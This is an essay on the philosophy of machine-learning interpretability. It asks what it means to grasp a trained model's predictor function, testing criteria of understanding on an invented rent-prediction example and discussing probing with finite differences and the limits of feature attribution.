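# Grasping a Predictor Function: Changing Inputs, Reading Plots and the Form in Which a Learned Model Is Written

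## Predictor functions and what there is to understand about them

Machine learning is a family of methods for programming computers by example. The developer sets up a procedure that finds rules in data for turning an input into an output, whereas a traditional programmer writes those rules. Often the developer cannot state the rules that the procedure found. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a survey of the philosophical work on the subject, describes interpretability as, very roughly, the degree to which people understand such systems.

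That description doesn't specify what a person is supposed to understand. One candidate is the mathematical function from inputs to predictions that a trained system computes, usually called the predictor function. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, uses the term "functional interpretability" for the degree to which a person understands this function as a whole.

### From data to a function

Most of the discussion concerns supervised learning, the dominant form of machine learning. It starts from a dataset of pairs, each with an input x and the correct output y. For example, x might describe a flat and y might be the rent its tenant pays. The developers choose a model M, a computing procedure with adjustable numbers called parameters. They also choose an optimisation procedure, which changes the parameters until the model's predictions are close to the recorded outputs, as measured by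 a loss function. They then test the model on pairs they kept out of the training, and if it does well there too, it generalises.

Once training has fixed the parameters, the model M assigns one output to every possible input. This assignment is the predictor function, f: X → Y. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, calls it the model's input-output profile, and so a property of M. The dataset contains a finite number of points, but f also covers the inputs between and beyond them, so a person who knew every pair in the dataset would still have to find out what f does elsewhere.

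### Two predictors of rent

An invented example will serve throughout. The inputs are a flat's floor area a, in square metres, and its distance d from the city centre, in kilometres. The output is a monthly rent in euros. Suppose that training one kind of model gives the linear predictor

f(a, d) = 300 + 12a − 50d,

which starts from 300 euros, adds 12 for each square metre and takes off 50 for each kilometre. Training another kind of model gives a predictor with four cells and a single rent in each:

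| Distance from centre | Floor area | Predicted rent |
|---|---|---|
| up to 3 km | up to 50 m² | 800 |
| up to 3 km | above 50 m² | 1,200 |
| above 3 km | up to 80 m² | 700 |
| above 3 km | above 80 m² | 1,000 |

For a flat of 60 square metres, 4 kilometres out, the linear predictor gives 300 + 720 − 200 = 820 euros. The same flat falls in the third cell of the other predictor, where the prediction is 700 euros. The two functions accept the same inputs and could have come from the same records, but their predictions for this flat differ by 120 euros.

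### Mechanism, function and representation

People often use "the model" to mean the machinery that produces the predictions, the function from inputs to predictions, or the formula or diagram on the page. These meanings are easy to confuse, and some disputes about whether a model is interpretable depend on which one the speaker has in mind.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan gives an example of one function computed by two mechanisms. The factorial of a whole number n is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so the factorial of 4 is 24. A recursive program and an iterative program return the same number for every n, but they reach it differently. The recursive program reduces the factorial of 4 to 4 times the factorial of 3, the factorial of 3 to 3 times the factorial of 2, and so on down to 1, then multiplies its way back up. The iterative program keeps a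 running product, which goes from 1 to 2 to 6 to 24. An engineer who needs to track the state of the calculation at every moment has a reason to prefer the iterative version.

Two neural networks with different parameters can also compute the same function. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, or neurons. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes changes to a network's parameters that keep its function the same. One is to swap two neurons in a layer together with their connections. Another, for networks whose neurons turn negative values into zero and pass positive values on unchanged, is to double everything that feeds into a neuron and halve the weights that lead out of it.

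A representation is a particular way of writing or drawing a predictor function, and here too one function has many. The linear rent predictor can also take the form

f(a, d) = 820 + 12(a − 60) − 50(d − 4).

This is the same function, since multiplying out the brackets gives back the first formula, but it now starts with the rent of the example flat, and the remaining terms show how the rents of other flats differ from it. We could also draw the four-cell predictor as a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions, or as a map of four rectangles with area along one side and distance along the other.

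The choice of representation matters because people can only access a function through some representation of it. The rent predictors assign outputs to infinitely many flats, too many to inspect one by one, so a person always works from a formula, a table, a tree, a plot or some sample of inputs and outputs. The complete list of a neural network's parameters, with the rules for combining them, is also a representation of its function, and it is exact. Yet Beisbart and Räz note that scientists who know all the parameters still do not understand the network's dynamics, because the interactions among so many neurons are too complex. An exact representation is evidently not enough for understanding, since the person must also be able to do something with it.

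Simple models are harder to tell apart from their predictors. The formula of the linear predictor describes the function and is also a recipe for computing it. Räz accepts that there is sometimes no absolute distinction between model and predictor, and he considers a model's inner workings where they help a person understand f.

### Which understanding is in question

People who ask to understand a machine-learning model may want quite different things, and several of them lie outside functional interpretability.

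Understanding a model is different from using it to understand the world. The linear predictor f adds 12 euros per square metre whatever landlords in the city actually charge, so a person can understand a predictor perfectly even if it is badly wrong about rents. Sullivan argues that understanding with a model is limited chiefly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and much less by the model's opacity. Räz and Beisbart have disputed this, and the debate continues. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, examines the conditions under which deep neural networks give people explanatory understanding of real phenomena, and Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, returns to Sullivan's comparison between machine-learning models and the toy models of science. Functional interpretability does not depend on the outcome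 of that debate, since it concerns only understanding of the model.

It is also not about how the function came to be. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) also separates transparency of the training algorithm from transparency of the whole model or its components. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) draws the distinction by noting that the output depends on the input, while the function depends on the training data and the optimisation procedure. For example, some face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because the training data consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. This explains the function by the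 data it was trained on. In the rent example, the function alone is enough to work out that 10 more square metres would add 120 euros, but "why 12 euros and not 15?" is a question about records and training. If the developers retrained the four-cell predictor on slightly different records, the boundary at 3 kilometres might move. The result would be a new function, which a person would have to grasp afresh.

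People can ask different questions about the same trained model. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) distinguishes four kinds, adapting a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr devised for explaining perception. What-questions concern the function from the system's input states to its output states. How-questions concern the intermediate states and steps, and where-questions concern the physical components that carry them out. Why-questions concern the fit between the function and some regularity in the environment. Zednik's example is a system that rates loan applicants. A bank teller who enters the data mostly needs to know which output each input produces. An engineer who has to repair the system needs to know how it works, and an examiner looking for discrimination needs to know why it rates people as it does.

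Functional interpretability belongs with the what-questions. Räz also places it under what Creel calls functional transparency, though the two match only loosely. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, as distinct from how the code implements that algorithm and how the program ran on particular hardware and data on a given occasion. Knowing the algorithm requires more than knowing the function. Someone who knows that a program returns factorials, without knowing whether it works recursively or iteratively, knows the function completely but not the algorithm.

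The last restriction is that functional interpretability concerns the function as a whole, whereas many tools of explainable AI explain one prediction at a time. For example, the predicted rent for the 60-square-metre flat at 4 kilometres is 700 because the flat lies more than 3 kilometres out and has no more than 80 square metres. This explanation is correct and complete for that flat, but it doesn't show that the prediction for the same flat at 2 kilometres would be 1,200. Creel warns against treating an explanation of a single prediction as an explanation of the whole function. A program's transparency would then depend on its simplest path, which might be easy to follow only because it leads straight to an error message.

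A question about a single prediction is also a question about f, or about part of it. Räz gives the example of a person who has received an unfavourable decision and asks which inputs close to their own would have reversed it. The question is deliberately limited to how f behaves near that person's inputs. Someone who grasped the whole function could answer it for any starting point, which is why Räz prefers global understanding to local explanation when both are available and other things, especially accuracy, are equal.

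### Understanding a function by grasping it

Räz proposes that we understand f to the extent that we grasp it, for example by observing how changes to the input change the output, or by examining its qualitative behaviour in a picture. Grasping is the part of understanding that involves the ability to take in a representation and reason with it, not a feeling of insight. It should be possible to teach, acquire and check a grasp of a function. Räz adds that without concrete criteria, "grasp" would only be a new label for the old problem, and he looks for these criteria in the philosophy of understanding.

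On this proposal, understanding comes in degrees, so it only has to claim that a predictor like the second one is easier to grasp with four cells than with forty. If understanding were yes-or-no, someone would have to name the number of cells at which such a predictor stops being understandable, and no number is an obvious choice.

Räz also separates what a person wants to understand from the information they use to understand it, which can be any information that helps. An outsider who can only submit inputs and read outputs has to work from f alone. A developer can also use the parameters and the training history, and may learn things about f that outside probing could not reveal. People affected by a model's decisions may therefore find its inner workings useful even when their questions are about its behaviour.

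Räz holds that some grasp of the predictor function f is arguably necessary for understanding a model, but not sufficient. He argues that understanding why a model behaves as it does means understanding how its predictions relate to the world, which requires some idea of what the predictions are. Zednik retells a story that fits this argument, while noting that it is probably apocryphal. A neural network learned to tell photographs of friendly tanks from photographs of enemy tanks, but it turned out to be sorting them by the weather, because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. To diagnose the fault, one first has to discover that the weather in a photograph affects the output, which is a fact about f. Knowing that weather has nothing to do with whose tank it is helps only after that discovery.

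Räz does not mention how-questions in his argument, but something similar seems to hold for them, because explaining how a model does something has to start with what it does. He also argues on practical grounds that supervised learning exists to make predictions, and that people who want to challenge a prediction must first know what it is.

Grasping f is not sufficient, partly because of everything set aside above, and an experiment with very small networks shows how much it can leave unexplained. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function of two binary inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They then searched exhaustively for explanations of how the network computed it. They tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both,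 each in several places in the network. They also found many sub-networks that computed XOR on their own, and more than one valid interpretation of what the neurons in a given sub-network represented. Anyone can grasp XOR completely from a table of four rows, but that table is consistent with all of these explanations. The linear rent predictor can't be written out as a finite table, because its output takes infinitely many values, so a person who grasps it must be doing something other than reading through a list.

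## Criteria for grasping, from the philosophy of understanding

A person who grasps a predictor function must be able to do something with it, but we still need to say what, and how someone else could check. Philosophers of science have proposed several tests of understanding. Räz borrows two of them for predictor functions, and two more are also relevant. These philosophers were thinking of physical theories, explanations of social facts, or reasons why something is so. Each test therefore needs some adapting to apply to a function such as f(a, d) = 300 + 12a − 50d.

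### What the criteria require

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, define understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences. A person who understands something can tell what would have happened if things had been different, what would happen if someone changed them, and how to bring about a desired outcome. Memorising true sentences is not enough, because the person has to use the knowledge to draw correct inferences. On their account, how much a person understands depends on how many correct inferences the person can make, how precise they are, and how much they matter for theory or practice.

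They say more specifically that understanding a model requires knowing how its properties change as a result of local changes in its assumptions. For a predictor function, an "assumption" could be an input or one of the numbers in the formula. In a formula for rent, adding 10 square metres to the flat changes an input, while raising the rate from 12 to 15 euros per square metre changes a parameter, which gives a different function. Räz applies the criterion to changes of input, which suits functional interpretability.

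Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, propose that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. One of their examples is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Someone familiar with the theory can see that heating a gas in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. For the rent predictor, the corresponding consequences are that larger flats always cost more, flats further out always cost less, and neither effect depends on the other.

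De Regt kept the criterion in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), with some qualifications. He applies it to a theory "in one or more of its representations", so a theory could be intelligible in one form and unintelligible in another. He also makes intelligibility relative to a scientific community, whose members may see at a glance what others cannot. In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of the book, Lawler points out that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so scientists who do not meet it may still find the theory intelligible in some other way. Lawler also finds that it does not allow for degrees of intelligibility. Räz's version does allow for degrees, since a person grasps a representation to the extent that they can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating.

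Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, begins with the idea that understanding a thing is connected with being able to manipulate it. Since understanding is mental, the manipulation must be mental too. Wilkenfeld concludes that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways, and that practical effects decide which representations qualify. For the rent predictor, the representation might be a mental picture of a tilted plane that the person can follow uphill and downhill. It might also be a rule of thumb, such as that about four extra square metres cancel out one extra kilometre of distance, which the person can scale up or reverse as needed.

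In that rule of thumb, moving one kilometre further out lowers the rent by 50 euros, while adding about four square metres raises it by the same amount. A person who can manipulate the rule will keep the two directions apart, but someone who has only memorised it may well mix them up.

In *Understanding Why*, Alison Hills (2016) describes a set of abilities, which she calls cognitive control, that a person has when they understand why something is so. Suppose that q is the reason why p. A person who understands this can follow someone else's explanation of why p and explain it in their own words. They can conclude p from q, and a similar p′ from a similar reason q′. They can also give q as the reason when they learn that p, and q′ when they learn that p′. In the rent example, p might be that the predictor gives 820 euros for a certain flat, and q that the flat has 60 square metres, lies 4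 kilometres out, and falls under the rule f. The corresponding statements about a flat of 70 square metres would be p′ and q′.

In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti give five necessary conditions for understanding a phenomenon to the highest conceivable extent, and argue against adding grasping as a sixth. But one of the five is intelligibility, and Räz uses "graspable" and "intelligible" for much the same thing, so part of the disagreement over grasping may be about words.

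### Four letting agents

To compare the criteria, suppose that a letting agency uses the linear predictor. The agency's input form accepts areas from 20 to 150 square metres in whole numbers, and distances from 0 to 10 kilometres in steps of 100 metres. That gives 131 areas and 101 distances, or 13,231 combinations, so the agency can print a complete table of predicted rents.

Four of its agents deal with the predictor in different ways:

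- The table-holder looks up each flat and reads off the rent. She has never looked for a pattern in the entries.
- The calculator user types an area and a distance into a device that a colleague has programmed with the formula. He has never thought about the formula itself.
- The reciter has learned by heart that the rent starts at 300 euros, rises by 12 per square metre and falls by 50 per kilometre. He can repeat this on request but can do nothing else with it.
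- The confident agent has worked in the housing market for years and feels sure how the predictor behaves. She believes that extra space adds more to the rent near the centre. For 10 extra square metres she would add 200 euros at 1 kilometre and 60 euros at 8 kilometres, whereas the predictor adds 120 euros in both places.

| | Kuorikoski and Ylikoski | De Regt and Dieks | Wilkenfeld | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
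| Table-holder | Yes, together with the table | Not met | No | In part |
| Calculator user | Yes, together with the calculator | Not met | No | In part |
| Reciter | No | Not met | No | No |
| Confident agent | Only as far as her answers are right | Met for the direction of each effect | Very little | No |

The reciter meets none of the criteria. He can recite true sentences, but he draws no inferences from them, can't put them in his own words, and can't adapt them to a new flat. He has a mental representation of the function but can't manipulate it, so he also fails Wilkenfeld's test.

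The confident agent does slightly better, because she is right that larger flats cost more and distant flats cost less. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would credit her for those inferences but not for her confidence. De Regt and Dieks would presumably credit her for recognizing the same two consequences, though she is wrong to think that area has the same effect everywhere. On Wilkenfeld's account, she has a mental representation and manipulates it fluently, but the representation is of little use because it keeps giving her wrong rents. The philosopher Søndergaard defends a later version of the view that understanding is an ability to manipulate representations, and argues that accuracy reduces to usability. If so, no separate requirement of truth is needed to exclude the confident agent. The abilities in Hills's account are abilities to get things right, and the confident agent lacks most of them.

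Whether the two agents with tools grasp the function depends on the criterion. The table-holder can use her table to answer any what-if question about a single flat. For example, if the flat grew from 60 to 70 square metres, the rent would rise from 820 to 940 euros. The calculator user can do the same, and can also enter flats that the agency's form would reject.

Yet Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would hesitate to say that the calculator user grasps the function. They distinguish merely using a computer simulation from fully understanding how it works. A mere user cannot tell where the simulation properly applies or infer what would happen if someone changed part of it. If the calculator user entered 20 square metres and 12 kilometres, the display would show a rent of minus 60 euros, which he could not have predicted.

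De Regt and Dieks's criterion gives no reason to credit either the table-holder or the calculator user with a grasp of the function. The table-holder can look up an entry without calculating, but to meet the criterion she has to recognise qualitative consequences, such as that rents fall with distance whatever the size of the flat, and she knows only single entries. The calculator user is in the same position. Because the criterion is only a sufficient condition, failing to meet it doesn't show that either of them lacks a grasp of the function.

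On Wilkenfeld's account, neither agent understands the function, because their representations are on a desk and not in their minds. But if the table-holder memorised all 13,231 entries, she would have a mental representation of the function that helped her serve clients. She might then meet his criterion, depending on whether retrieving an entry counts as manipulating the representation. It would be strange if she came to understand the function just by memorising the table.

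The table-holder has some of the abilities in Hills's criterion but lacks others. She can conclude from the facts about the flat that the rent is 820 euros, and do the same for similar flats. With patience, she can also work backwards from a rent. But if a client asks her why the rent is 820, she can only point to the entry, because she has no explanation to put into her own words.

### Whether the table-holder grasps the function

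The argument that she does grasp the function has four premises:

1. To understand something is to be able to make correct what-if inferences about it, and the number and precision of these inferences determine how much a person understands.
2. For a predictor function, a what-if question asks what the output would be if the input were different.
3. The table contains the correct output for every input that the function accepts.
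4. The table-holder can find and read every entry, and so can answer every such question correctly and exactly.

Therefore, the table-holder understands the function as well as anyone could.

Most people would probably resist this conclusion and reply that the table-holder can't anticipate what the function does without working through the cases. Suppose a client asks whether moving further out ever raises the rent. A colleague who grasps the formula sees the minus sign in front of 50d and says no. The table-holder has to compare each flat with the one 100 metres further out, which takes 13,100 comparisons, to be certain of the same answer.

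This reply is weak against the first premise, because it works only if understanding requires the ability to anticipate results without calculation. De Regt's criterion makes that ability only sufficient for understanding. The reply is stronger against the second premise, which defines what-if questions too narrowly. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski include questions about how to bring about a desired change, and a person can also ask how the output behaves over a whole range of inputs.

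Suppose a client likes the predicted rent of the 60-square-metre flat at 4 kilometres, which is 820 euros, and wants to know which other flats have the same predicted rent. Nine flats in the table do, including this one, from 45 square metres at 400 metres to 85 square metres at 10 kilometres. The table-holder can find them by searching the whole table. A person who grasps the formula can reason that 5 more square metres add 60 euros and 1.2 more kilometres subtract 60 euros, so making both changes to one flat in the series gives the next.

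With the second premise corrected in this way, the table-holder's understanding is uneven even by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard. She answers questions about single flats perfectly but is slow and error-prone on questions about many flats at once. The table lacks what they call "cognitive salience", the ease with which a person can use a model to draw inferences. They count it as epistemically relevant because it affects how many inferences the person can draw and how reliable these are.

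A defender of the table-holder can answer that this assesses the wrong thing. According to the theory of extended cognition, thinking can take place partly in objects outside the head, such as notebooks, diagrams and computers. In *Where is the understanding?*, Toon uses this theory to argue that understanding often extends across brain, body and world. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski similarly treat a scientist and a scientific model together as the subject that understands when the scientist uses the model as an external aid to inference.

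Kuorikoski and Ylikoski use the example of Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. Two kinds of agents occupy the squares of a checkerboard, and any agent who is unhappy with the neighbourhood moves to an empty square. Even if the agents only want to avoid being in a small minority, such as less than a third of their neighbours, their moves set off further moves until the board is highly segregated. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that nobody could work out the conditions for such cascades unaided, because each agent's choice depends on the others'. People can work them out with the board or a computer, and it would be odd to deny that they have understood something as a result.

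If we treat the table-holder and her table as a single subject, her failure to anticipate the answer may not be a problem. With a search program, the 13,100 comparisons would take a fraction of a second, and she and her table together would answer the client's question about moving outward as quickly as the colleague with the formula.

This defence makes grasping too easy. A person with a large neural network on a laptop can submit any input and read the output, so the person and the laptop together can answer every what-if question about a single input, exactly as the table-holder can. With search software they could answer many general questions too. If grasping required nothing more, anyone who could run a trained model would grasp its predictor function, and a neural network would differ little from a linear formula in this respect. The notion of grasping would no longer mark the distinction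 that people introduced it to mark. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can avoid this result through their distinction between using a simulation and understanding it, but that distinction depends on what the user can infer, so the person's own abilities matter again.

Much of the dispute disappears once we specify who or what is supposed to understand the predictor. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues of what it could mean for AI systems to understand, recommends stating exactly which system is supposed to understand which target. It distinguishes a system with access to outside resources from a distributed system, in which no single part need have the understanding. Its human example of the first is graduates who understand logic with pencil and paper, and of the second, a scientific community that understands consciousness. In these terms, the table-holder and her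 table may together understand the predictor well, even though she understands very little of it herself.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski suggest measuring a tool's contribution by comparing the correct what-if inferences that people can make with it and without it. The table-holder can make none without her table. The colleague who has worked with the formula can put the page away and still say that 10 more square metres add 120 euros at any distance.

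The comparison does not yield a sharp boundary between a person's own grasp and the work of a tool. A formula on paper is also an external aid, and few people could hold one with twenty inputs in their heads. But someone who reasons from a formula still makes most of the inferences themselves, while someone who presses a key leaves them to the device. To judge what a person grasps, it seems reasonable to let them look at the representation and ask what they can conclude from it themselves.

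### Why the feeling of understanding is not a criterion

The confident agent's certainty does not count towards any of the four criteria, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) explains why it should not. Understanding is an ability, whereas the sense of understanding is a feeling that usually accompanies it. The feeling is useful because it gives people the confidence to try things and signals when they can stop looking for more information. But either can occur without the other. The feeling also tends to come all at once, although understanding comes in degrees.

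Psychologists have measured how far the feeling of understanding can mislead. Ylikoski describes experiments by Frank Keil and his colleagues, including Leonid Rozenblit, in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale of knowledge and rated how well they knew the workings of various devices and systems. They then had to explain these workings in detail, and after each explanation they rated their initial knowledge again. They gave another rating after answering questions that experts consider central, and a last one after reading an expert's explanation. Their ratings dropped strongly, and many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Keil calls this effect the illusion of depth of understanding. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and narratives much more accurately.

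Rozenblit and Keil suggest four causes, most of which could easily affect people who work with predictor functions. People may mistake what they can read off an object in front of them for what they have in their minds, as the table-holder might if she felt she knew the rents. They may grasp how something works at a high level and assume they also know the details. An agent who knows that distance lowers the rent might feel she knows by how much. People also rarely have to explain how things work, so they have little record of past failures.

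The remaining cause is that people often don't know what a complete explanation would look like, which makes it hard to test themselves. Testing is easier with predictor functions, because the trained model gives the correct answer to any question about a single input. The confident agent could discover her mistake in a minute by entering two pairs of flats.

J. D. Trout (2002) attacks the sense of understanding on broader grounds. As Ylikoski reports the argument, people are overconfident in general, so the feeling of understanding is highly unreliable, and Trout would give up the notion of understanding as well. The argument is vulnerable because some psychologists have questioned, on theoretical and methodological grounds, whether a general overconfidence bias exists. Keil's results do not depend on such a bias, since they concern an effect that is mostly specific to explanatory understanding.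 They are a reason to distrust the feeling while keeping the notion of understanding as an ability.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski warn that easy-to-use simulation software can encourage the illusion, because playing with a model may keep people from thinking about the background assumptions they need before applying it to the world. The confident agent makes the opposite error when she mistakes her considerable knowledge of the housing market for knowledge of the predictor.

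### Whether abilities are understanding or only a sign of it

All four criteria give weight to what a person can do. A critic could accept them as tests of understanding and still deny that understanding consists in passing them. Lawler objects to de Regt's criterion on these grounds, arguing that recognising a theory's consequences seems to be a manifestation of its intelligibility, not a condition for it. By the same reasoning, a good agent answers questions about the rent predictor correctly because she understands the function, so her understanding must be whatever enables her to answer.

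Kuorikoski and Ylikoski reply that the criteria for attributing understanding are public. People judge whether someone understands by whether that person makes the right inferences, without trying to look into their mind. If someone proposes that a mental model lies behind the performance, we judge the model by the performance, not the other way round. Ylikoski allows that having a mental model may be a causal condition for understanding, but he refuses to equate the two. This reply explains how people find out who understands, but it doesn't settle what understanding is, because the critic can agree that inferences are the only public evidence of it.

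Chen and colleagues divide accounts of understanding into ability-based and model-based ones. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in performance or patterns of behaviour, while on model-based accounts it consists in something internal, such as a representation of how the parts of the target depend on one another. Wilkenfeld's criterion seems to combine the two, since it requires both a representation and the ability to use it. The accounts of De Regt and Dieks, Hills, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski are closer to the ability-based side.

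Chen and colleagues illustrate the division with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of observations, and EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws. On one test, LOOK-UP scores 83 per cent and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because its formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone with a model-based account will prefer EQUATION because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. Someone with an ability-based account can also prefer EQUATION if the account requires generalisation, because LOOK-UP has no answer for a time missing from its table.

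The rent table is a harder case because it has no missing entries. The table-holder gives the correct rent for any single flat the form accepts, as does a colleague who uses the formula. On an ability-based account, her grasp can still be shown to fall short, but only through questions about many flats at once. The shortfall is more direct on a model-based account, because neither the table nor her mind contains the rule of 12 euros per square metre, even though every pair of neighbouring entries conforms to it.

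A model-based account has to specify which internal properties matter, and it must require more than their presence. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and note that we might be reluctant to say that this person understands the law. The reciter is a similar case. An ability-based account has to justify inferring a general ability from a limited number of observed answers. An agent who gives the right rent for twenty flats may grasp the function, or may only have memorized those twenty rents.

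The critic is therefore right about any actual test, because a finite set of correct answers is only evidence of a more general ability or an internal representation. The two kinds of account differ on whether two people grasp a function equally if both could answer every possible question about it equally well and quickly, but one reasons from a rule and the other recalls stored answers. Human memory is so limited that such a pair is unlikely for all but the smallest functions. The distinction matters more in practice for machines, which can store very large tables.

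Chen and colleagues also apply their framework to people who want to understand an AI system. A model-based approach requires them to have a mental model of the system's relevant internal properties, while an ability-based approach requires them to be able to answer what-if questions about its performance. For a predictor function, the mental model could also be of the function itself. A person who thinks of the rent predictor as a tilted plane can use that mental model to answer many questions correctly, but may know nothing about the parameters or code that produce the predictions.

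Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, argues more directly that what-if inferences are not enough for understanding. He uses an example from David Lewis, in which Lewis writes a letter of recommendation for X. Thanks to the letter, X gets a job, meets a partner there, and eventually has grandchildren. One account of why the grandchildren exist includes the job, the meeting and the children. Another includes that X's dissertation had impressed Lewis, that the letter went by post, and that an admirer of Lewis sat on the hiring committee. Siegel holds that the two accounts answer the same number of what-if questions, but that only the first makes clear how the letter led to the grandchildren. He concludes that understanding requires a distinctive mental state, the kind a reader has when grasping how a story's events bear on its outcome.

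Kuorikoski and Ylikoski have a possible answer, since they never treated all what-if inferences as equal. Knowing that there would be no grandchildren if X had not met the partner is arguably worth more than knowing the same about a lost letter. They could also appeal to cognitive salience. Siegel thinks that idea is on the right track, but he wants to know why some explanations are easier to follow than others, and he thinks the answer lies in the mental state.

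The rent table and the formula raise the same issue for predictor functions, because they support exactly the same inferences in principle about the flats that the form accepts, yet people can draw many more of them from the formula. On Siegel's view, the formula would have this advantage because it makes available a state of mind that the table doesn't. On Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's view, the advantage consists in the additional inferences that a person with ordinary memory and patience can draw. Experimenters can count those inferences by giving people one representation or the other and asking them questions, but it is much less clear how they would detect the state of mind except through the answers.

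## Local manipulation: changing an input and watching the output

Someone who has neither a formula nor a table can still submit inputs to a trained model and compare the outputs. According to Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, people usually come to understand a model better by manipulating it, which includes just "toying with it". In the simplest case, local manipulation, a person starts from one input, changes it slightly and observes how the output changes. Each trial, or probe, yields a fact about the predictor function. How much the person can infer from it about the rest of the function depends on what they already know about the function's form.

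### Finite differences and derivatives

There are two common ways to measure the result of a probe, which Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, review and compare. The first is the finite difference

f(x₁, …, xⱼ + h, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ),

which is the change in the output when input j moves by a step h and the other inputs stay where they are. Dividing it by h gives a rate of change. The second measure, the partial derivative, is the value that this rate approaches as h shrinks towards zero.

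Both rent predictors accept the flat of 60 square metres at 4 kilometres, so we can probe them from the same starting point:

| Change to the flat | Linear predictor | Four-cell predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m² more | +120 | 0 |
| 21 m² more | +252 | +300 |
| 1 km closer | +50 | +500 |
| 1 km further out | −50 | 0 |
| Partial derivative for area | 12 per m² | 0 |
| Partial derivative for distance | −50 per km | 0 |

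If an agent adds 10 square metres to the flat and the four-cell predictor's output does not change, the agent has learned only that the predicted rents at 60 and 70 square metres are equal when the distance is 4 kilometres. The prediction still depends on area, because it is 300 euros higher for a flat of 81 square metres at the same distance.

The partial derivatives of the four-cell predictor are zero at every flat that is not on a boundary between cells. An agent could measure them with tiny steps at a thousand flats, get zero nearly every time, and grow more confident in the wrong conclusion that all flats cost the same. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore consider derivatives unsuitable for tree-based models, whose predictions are constant within regions, and prefer finite differences with steps large enough to cross a boundary. They also warn against derivatives for curved functions.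 In one of their examples, using the slope at 0.5 to predict the output at 1.5 produces an error almost as large as the actual change.

A large step can also mislead by hiding where the prediction changes. The 21 extra square metres add 300 euros, an average of about 14 euros per square metre, but the whole increase comes when the area passes 80. Scholbeck and colleagues propose detecting such cases with a measure that compares the function with a straight line between the two ends of the step. The measure equals 1 if the function follows the line exactly, and it is negative if the line fits worse than a constant equal to the function's average over the step. For the step from 60 to 81 square metres, it is about −5.35.

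The right step size depends on the question and the units. A change of one kilogram in a patient's weight is a step of 1 if the model takes kilograms and 1,000 if it takes grams. The step can also be one standard deviation of the recorded values, so that it is typical of the differences between real cases.

People also misread zeros in the scores that feature attribution methods give to inputs. These methods, of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two of the best known, divide a single prediction among its inputs. In a study of cancer trials, researchers took scores close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that such scores do not justify that conclusion. In both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the scores must add up to the difference between the prediction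 and a baseline, such as the average prediction. In an additive function, each input must also get the score it would get by itself. For the linear rent predictor, area's score is therefore 12 times the difference between the flat's area and the average area. If the average area is 60 square metres, the same as our flat's, area scores zero, though 10 more square metres would still add 120 euros.

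Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, no method that meets both requirements can guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds to a small change in an input. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain derivatives did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. For questions about small changes, it therefore seems safer to change the input and observe the output.

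### When local-to-global inference is valid

With the linear predictor, an agent can add 10 square metres to one flat's floor area, see how much the prediction changes, and know that it would change by the same amount for any other flat. Räz notes that only linear models have this property.

Suppose that f is differentiable everywhere, and that a step of size h in input j always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the starting point. The partial derivative for input j is then also the same everywhere, and we can call it wⱼ. Now subtract w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from f. The remainder has a derivative of zero in every input at every point, so it must be a constant β. Therefore

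f(x) = β + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ,

which is linear plus a constant. Conversely, in any function of this form a step of h in input j changes the output by wⱼh from every starting point.

The proof requires f to be differentiable everywhere. The four-cell predictor is not differentiable at its cell boundaries, where all its changes occur, and its derivatives are zero everywhere else.

An agent must know that the function is linear to use this result, because infinitely many functions would give the same outputs for any finite set of probes. Methods such as LIME, which approximate a model near one input with a linear formula, do not remove this limit, since the approximation may fail further away.

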